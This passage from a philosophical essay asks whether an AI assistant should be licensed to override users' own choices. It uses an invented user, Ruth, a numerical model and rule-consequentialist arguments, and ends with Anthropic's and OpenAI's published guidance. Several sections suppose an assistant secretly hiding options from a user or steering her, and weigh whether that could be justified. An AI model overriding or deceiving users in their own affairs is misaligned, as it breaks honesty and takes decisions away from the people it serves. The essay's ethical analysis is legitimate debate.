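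All these arguments depend on the risk of error in deciding when to override people's choices. A company that calibrated its assistant well and tested it in trials could answer them, and the reason for allowing no exceptions to deference would disappear. Sartorius's argument therefore only postpones the contingency objection. A deference policy would remain justified as forecasting improved only if permission to override caused harms that accuracy does not remove.

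### What a licence costs people who are never overridden

People tell an adviser less if the adviser can use what they say to stop them. Ruth mentions her bad knee, and the winter she spent working alone, because she expects advice. If the assistant could block the shop, she would have a reason to leave both out, and its forecasts would get worse. In the invented example, a predictor with a correlation of 0.7 produces a gain of 0.038 points per user. If users became guarded and the correlation fell to 0.6, about a third of that gain would disappear. The assistant would also give worse advice to people who only wanted advice.

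*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a related problem inside firms, where a boss and a subordinate can each put effort into finding out which project is best. The more likely the boss is to be well informed and overrule the subordinate, the less effort the subordinate makes. Similarly, a user who expects her assistant to catch any bad plan has less reason to find out about rents herself.

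Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) reports laboratory experiments in which one participant decided how much to give up for another's benefit, and the recipient could first set a modest minimum. Most participants gave less when the recipient set one. But they were making an effort for someone else, while Ruth's plans are for herself, so she has more reason than they did to keep trying, whatever the assistant is allowed to do.

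Philip Pettit goes further in *The Consequentialist Can Recognise Rights* (1988), arguing that people can enjoy some benefits only if others do not decide case by case whether to provide them. Someone whose freedom lasts only as long as another person's calculations favour it is at that person's mercy. To give her secure independence, the other person has to stop calculating whether to respect her freedom. So a person who cares only about results can have a reason to treat her as having a right.

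Some people clearly value this security. In a review of *In Our Best Interest*, Jason Hanna's 2018 defence of paternalism, Cohen describes a person who would like to succeed, but would rather be free to fail by her own decisions than live under an arrangement that could prevent those decisions. She loses something as soon as a company licenses its assistant to override her, even if the assistant never does.

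There is little direct evidence on how people react to assistants that overstep. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study with 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios in which AI assistants took different amounts of initiative. People broadly accepted the milder interventions, termed soft paternalism, but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, even though they did not always think that such actions reduced their autonomy. So a questionnaire about perceived autonomy, the usual measure in self-determination theory, could miss some of what people object to. Their resistance suggests that a licence to override has a drawback, but it does not show that they would confide less or end up worse off.

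### Adding the cost to the example

Let k be the average wellbeing a user loses because the assistant is allowed to override people, whether or not it ever overrides her. D already includes the harm to those who are overridden, so k covers only other losses, such as guardedness, lost initiative and the loss of secure freedom. Allowing overrides raises average wellbeing only if the gain per user from overriding is larger than k.

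| Cost k per user | Correlation with D above which the licence pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 0.03 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Above 0.085 | Never |

An average loss of 0.03 points per user is small, equivalent to one user in ten losing 0.3 points and the others losing nothing. Yet it rules out a licence for the predictor with a correlation of 0.6, which would otherwise justify overriding 16% of users. If k is above 0.085, even a perfect predictor cannot justify a licence, because its total gain is 0.084 points per user.

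The table assumes that k stays the same as forecasts improve, but the part of k that comes from fear of mistakes would shrink. Suppose k is 0.2 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation, so that users mind the licence only to the extent that the assistant gets things wrong. With a correlation of 0.6, k is 0.08 and the gain is only 0.025. With a correlation of 0.9, k is 0.02 and the gain is 0.068, so the licence is worthwhile.

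Other harms could grow instead. As the correlation rises from 0.3 to 1, the assistant goes from overriding 2% of users to overriding 27%. In Aghion and Tirole's model, more frequent overruling discourages people more. Pettit's benefit does not depend on accuracy, because Ruth depends on a perfect forecaster's approval as much as on an imperfect one's.

So a deference policy holds up however accurate forecasts become only if the harms of overriding users that do not shrink with accuracy are large enough, which in the example means above 0.084 points per user. Nobody knows whether they are. A company could start to find out by giving a random half of its users an assistant with a licence to override them that it almost never used, telling them about the licence, and comparing the two halves' wellbeing a year later. This would miss any harm that builds up as overrides become common.

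### Hanna's case against relying on rules

Hanna holds that benefiting a person is always a valid reason to intervene, and that intervention is permissible if it serves her best interest, all things considered, and does not wrong anyone else. According to Cohen, Hanna thinks many complaints about paternalism are really complaints about doing it badly. For example, if drug laws in the United States systematically disadvantage people of colour, that is a reason to object to how legislators designed and applied them, but it does not show that protecting people from drugs is a bad reason for a law.

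The same distinction applies to rules adopted for their results. Hanna could agree that a company should forbid its assistant to override anyone, because the assistant would often misjudge and users would become guarded. He could still say that the benefit to Ruth is a reason to stop her. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects the rule to explain why overriding her is wrong, but a company that only wants a good policy can accept it.

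Glod, a libertarian philosopher who surveys such arguments, gives the paternalist's reply to the worry about abuse, which is that almost any law can be abused. Police forces use traffic laws to raise money by fining people for going one mile per hour over the limit, but nobody concludes that there should be no traffic laws. Someone who wants to rule out all paternalistic laws has to show that they are so prone to abuse that people would be better off without any. This compares rules by their results, and a company could do the same by including the risk of abuse in k.

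Glod also remarks that private paternalism is better suited to case-by-case evaluation, and state paternalism to argument on principle. An AI assistant belongs to a private company, but it is more like a state than a friend in that it applies one set of instructions to millions of people its makers don't know.

Another of Hanna's arguments threatens the policy more. He points out that if seat-belt laws were ever insulting, hardly anyone feels insulted by them now, so the objection to paternalism can't rest on a feeling that fades. Part of k might fade in the same way. If users grew used to the licence and k fell from 0.09 to 0.02, a licence that had never been worth having would become worthwhile for any predictor with a correlation above about 0.56. However, seat belts interfere with very little, and getting used to something does not always make it harmless. People used to an assistant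 that catches their mistakes may plan the least carefully.

### Secret licences

Most of the loss k arises because users know about the licence. If the company told nobody, that part would disappear, at least until somebody found out. Ruth would keep confiding in an assistant that had hidden the cheaper premises from her.

But the company would have to keep the whole policy secret. With ten million users and a predictor that has a correlation of 0.6, the assistant overrides about 1.6 million people. If each override has a one in a million chance of coming to light, the chance that at least one does is about 80%. A leaked instruction could reveal the policy even sooner. Users would then stop trusting even honest warnings, because they could not tell them from steering. A company that secretly overrode only a hundred people might escape detection, but the average gain to its users would be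 close to zero.

Hooker considers a lie that would almost certainly go undiscovered. Your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, and nobody could have seen you. The truth will annoy her and create tension between you, so lying has the better expected result. Act-consequentialism judges each act by its own results, so it implies that you should lie, but rule-consequentialism implies that you should not, because the best code forbids lying except to prevent a disaster. By the same reasoning, hiding the premises from Ruth is wrong even if she never finds out.

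Hooker also accepts a publicity condition, which requires moral rules to be suitable for everyone to know about. He borrows Rawls's test, that "general awareness of their universal acceptance would have desirable effects". Under this test, a rule that permits secret steering must produce good results even when everybody knows about it. Even if Ruth never learned of a particular omission, she would know that any list the assistant gave her might leave things out for her own good, so the costs of the licence would return.

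It is less clear that someone who cares only about results can require publicity. If publicity matters only for its results, a secret licence with better results is a justified exception. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek accept something like this. They argue that an act can be right if it stays secret, even if doing it openly would be wrong. If publicity is required for some other reason, the defence of the policy no longer depends only on results. Hooker can require publicity because he doesn't start from results alone. He thinks of morality as a shared practice and defends rule-consequentialism by arguing that it fits people's considered convictions.

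### Adding exceptions to the rule

Critics also say that rule-consequentialism collapses into case-by-case judgment. If a company chooses whichever rule has the best results, it should apparently prefer "never override anyone, except when the forecast is certain" to a plain ban on overriding people. It could then add an exception for every other case in which the ban did harm, until following the rule led to the same decisions as judging each case separately.

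The standard reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls excellent, is to compare rules by what happens if people are taught them and accept them. When rules have many exceptions, people are tempted to decide that one applies, and others are unsure what to expect. Such rules are also harder to teach. Suppose a complicated code would do five units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it, but teaching it would use up seven units, while teaching the simple code would use up one. The simple code is then better by one unit.

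The point about teaching is weaker for software, since a company may be able to give every copy of an assistant a complicated rule almost as easily as a simple one. But users also need to know the rule. Ruth can rely on "it will never override me", but a policy with a dozen exceptions that depend on forecasts she never sees would be hardly different for her from having no policy. So the company has reason to allow only exceptions that users can recognise, such as a brief delay to prevent a death.

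Even an exception for large gains may not be worth having. With the earlier one-point threshold, a perfect predictor would gain only 0.0054 points per user, because so few people qualify. A loss of 0.006 points per user would outweigh that. But a narrow exception would probably worry people less than a broad one, so k might be smaller too.

Another old complaint is that rule-consequentialists worship rules, keeping to them even when the result is terrible. Hooker answers that his rule to prevent disasters overrides other rules, so someone may break a promise if that is the only way to prevent a death or long-lasting misery. He denies that this rule brings back case-by-case judgment, since small gains never trigger it.

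This answer is a problem for a deference policy, because "long-lasting misery" might describe the old age the assistant predicts for Ruth. If the disaster rule covers harm that competent people bring on themselves, a bad enough forecast will justify overriding them. A company could limit the exception to imminent death or grave injury, but then its assistant would knowingly let some people ruin their lives.

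The company can reply that it cannot have a deference policy for everyone and an unannounced exception for Ruth. An assistant that would stop her if it were certain enough could override other users too, and everyone who knows this has less reason to trust it. This is a good reply as long as there are other users and a future to consider. But if the company will shut the assistant down tomorrow, Ruth is its last user, and nobody will ever learn what it did, there is no trust left to protect. Someone who looks only at the results of this act then has no reason to file her forms.

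### Whether the view is coherent

Hooker's theory still forbids hiding the premises from Ruth in that final case, because the code that would be best for people generally to accept forbids lying. Critics find it incoherent to choose rules solely for their good results and then condemn the act with the best results.

Hooker answers that rule-consequentialism claims only that people should select rules by their results and that those rules determine which acts are wrong. The theory includes no commitment to doing as much good as possible, and its defenders need not have one either. They can accept it because it explains and justifies our firm convictions about right and wrong better than any other available theory.

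Someone who defends deference only on grounds of wellbeing cannot easily use this answer. The encyclopedia grants that it is less viable for people who start from a commitment to judging by results, as this person does. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker himself criticises arguments that start from good results, partly because a belief can be useful without being true. A company might get the best results if its staff believed that overriding Ruth would be wrong, but that would not make overriding her wrong.

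Hooker himself gives independent weight to moral convictions, perhaps including the conviction that it would be wrong to hide the premises from Ruth. That is a sensible way to argue, but it gives up the words "and only because" in the wellbeing ground, since deference then no longer rests only on the claim that it makes people's lives go better.

Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, thinks a version of the objection survives Hooker's answer. Rule-consequentialists select rules by how much good they do, which suggests that more good is always better, and it is natural to add that people have more moral reason to do whatever produces more good. If so, people have most moral reason to override Ruth whenever that would do the most good, and a theory that forbids overriding her seems to tell them to act against the balance of moral reasons. Rajczi examines several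 ways out and concludes that the objection reveals serious drawbacks but is not fatal, so one has to compare the theory as a whole with its rivals.

A company could avoid the dispute by saying that overriding Ruth would be the right act, but that the best assistant to build is one that won't do it. Hooker thinks separating the policy from the judgment about the act is very counterintuitive for people, since it means that someone can follow the procedure that morality recommends and still act wrongly. It is less strange for a product. A manufacturer can reasonably fit its lorries with speed limiters while knowing that a limiter will someday delay a driver who is rushing someone to hospital. The company makes one choice about what to build and judges it by the results for all its users. The assistant would therefore file Ruth's forms, even though the company thinks it would be better to stop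 her.

### When the best rule changes

The contingency objection also applies to rules adopted for their results. The encyclopedia lists two versions of it among the objections to rule-consequentialism. One is that some moral rules hold necessarily, while rule-consequentialism makes them depend on facts that could have been different. The other is that rule-consequentialism makes them depend on the wrong facts. In the example, if k is 0.03 and a new model raises the correlation from 0.6 to 0.7, the best rule changes from banning overrides to permitting them, and Ruth loses her protection.

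Rules chosen for their results change more slowly than forecasts. A bad forecast for Ruth is not enough to change the rule, because the company needs evidence about its users in general. Hooker's theory also favours caution about changing rules. According to the encyclopedia, social change regularly has unexpected, mostly bad consequences, so if two codes seem equally good, people should prefer the one closer to the morality they already have. And under a publicity condition, the company would have to announce a new licence, which would give Ruth time to file her forms or move to another assistant.

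The more important question is which facts support the rule. People everywhere may confide less, try less and feel less free under someone who is allowed to overrule them, however wise that person is. If so, the deference policy rests on the kind of general psychological fact that Rawls allows, and better forecasts alone will not undermine it. But if the main problem with letting assistants overrule people is that assistants make mistakes, the policy depends on the current state of the technology, and its defenders should expect to abandon it as forecasts improve.

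The case for deferring also depends on what other companies do. Hooker discusses Douglas Portmore's objection that people may have no good reason to follow a rule that requires sacrifice if nobody else follows it and following it achieves nothing. Derek Parfit replied that the best code would itself excuse people from sacrifices that do no good. If users cannot tell assistants apart and most assistants secretly steer them, a single company that deferred would gain little of the trust that was its reason for deferring. On Parfit's reply, it might then be free to stop.

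### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

In their published guidance on model behaviour, Anthropic and OpenAI both favour deference in cases like Ruth's. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour autonomy. The stated reasons include respect for people's choices and concern for their long-term flourishing. Claude may tell Ruth that it disagrees, but it should normally help her.

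Deference to competent users in their own affairs is a strong default that leaves room for judgment. Anthropic says that it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and it reserves absolute prohibitions for a short list of matters, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Overriding competent users in their own affairs is not on that list. Anthropic thinks firm rules make most sense where errors would be severe, where a model's judgment may be unreliable, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Sartorius could have given the first two reasons.

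The constitution is stricter about deception, and says Claude should not tell even white lies. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems justified in one conversation could damage trust in Claude everywhere. This rule is very close to a ban on secret overrides, and a rule-consequentialist could defend it in the same way.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people and aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. The assistant may push back if a request conflicts with a user's long-term interests, but should respect her final decision. It should not steer her by concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively, so it may not hide the cheaper premises. OpenAI presents this deference mainly as a matter of users' freedom and does not make it depend on evidence that people do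 better when others defer to them. Both companies expect to revise their documents, so users have no guarantee that the passages about their own affairs will stay.
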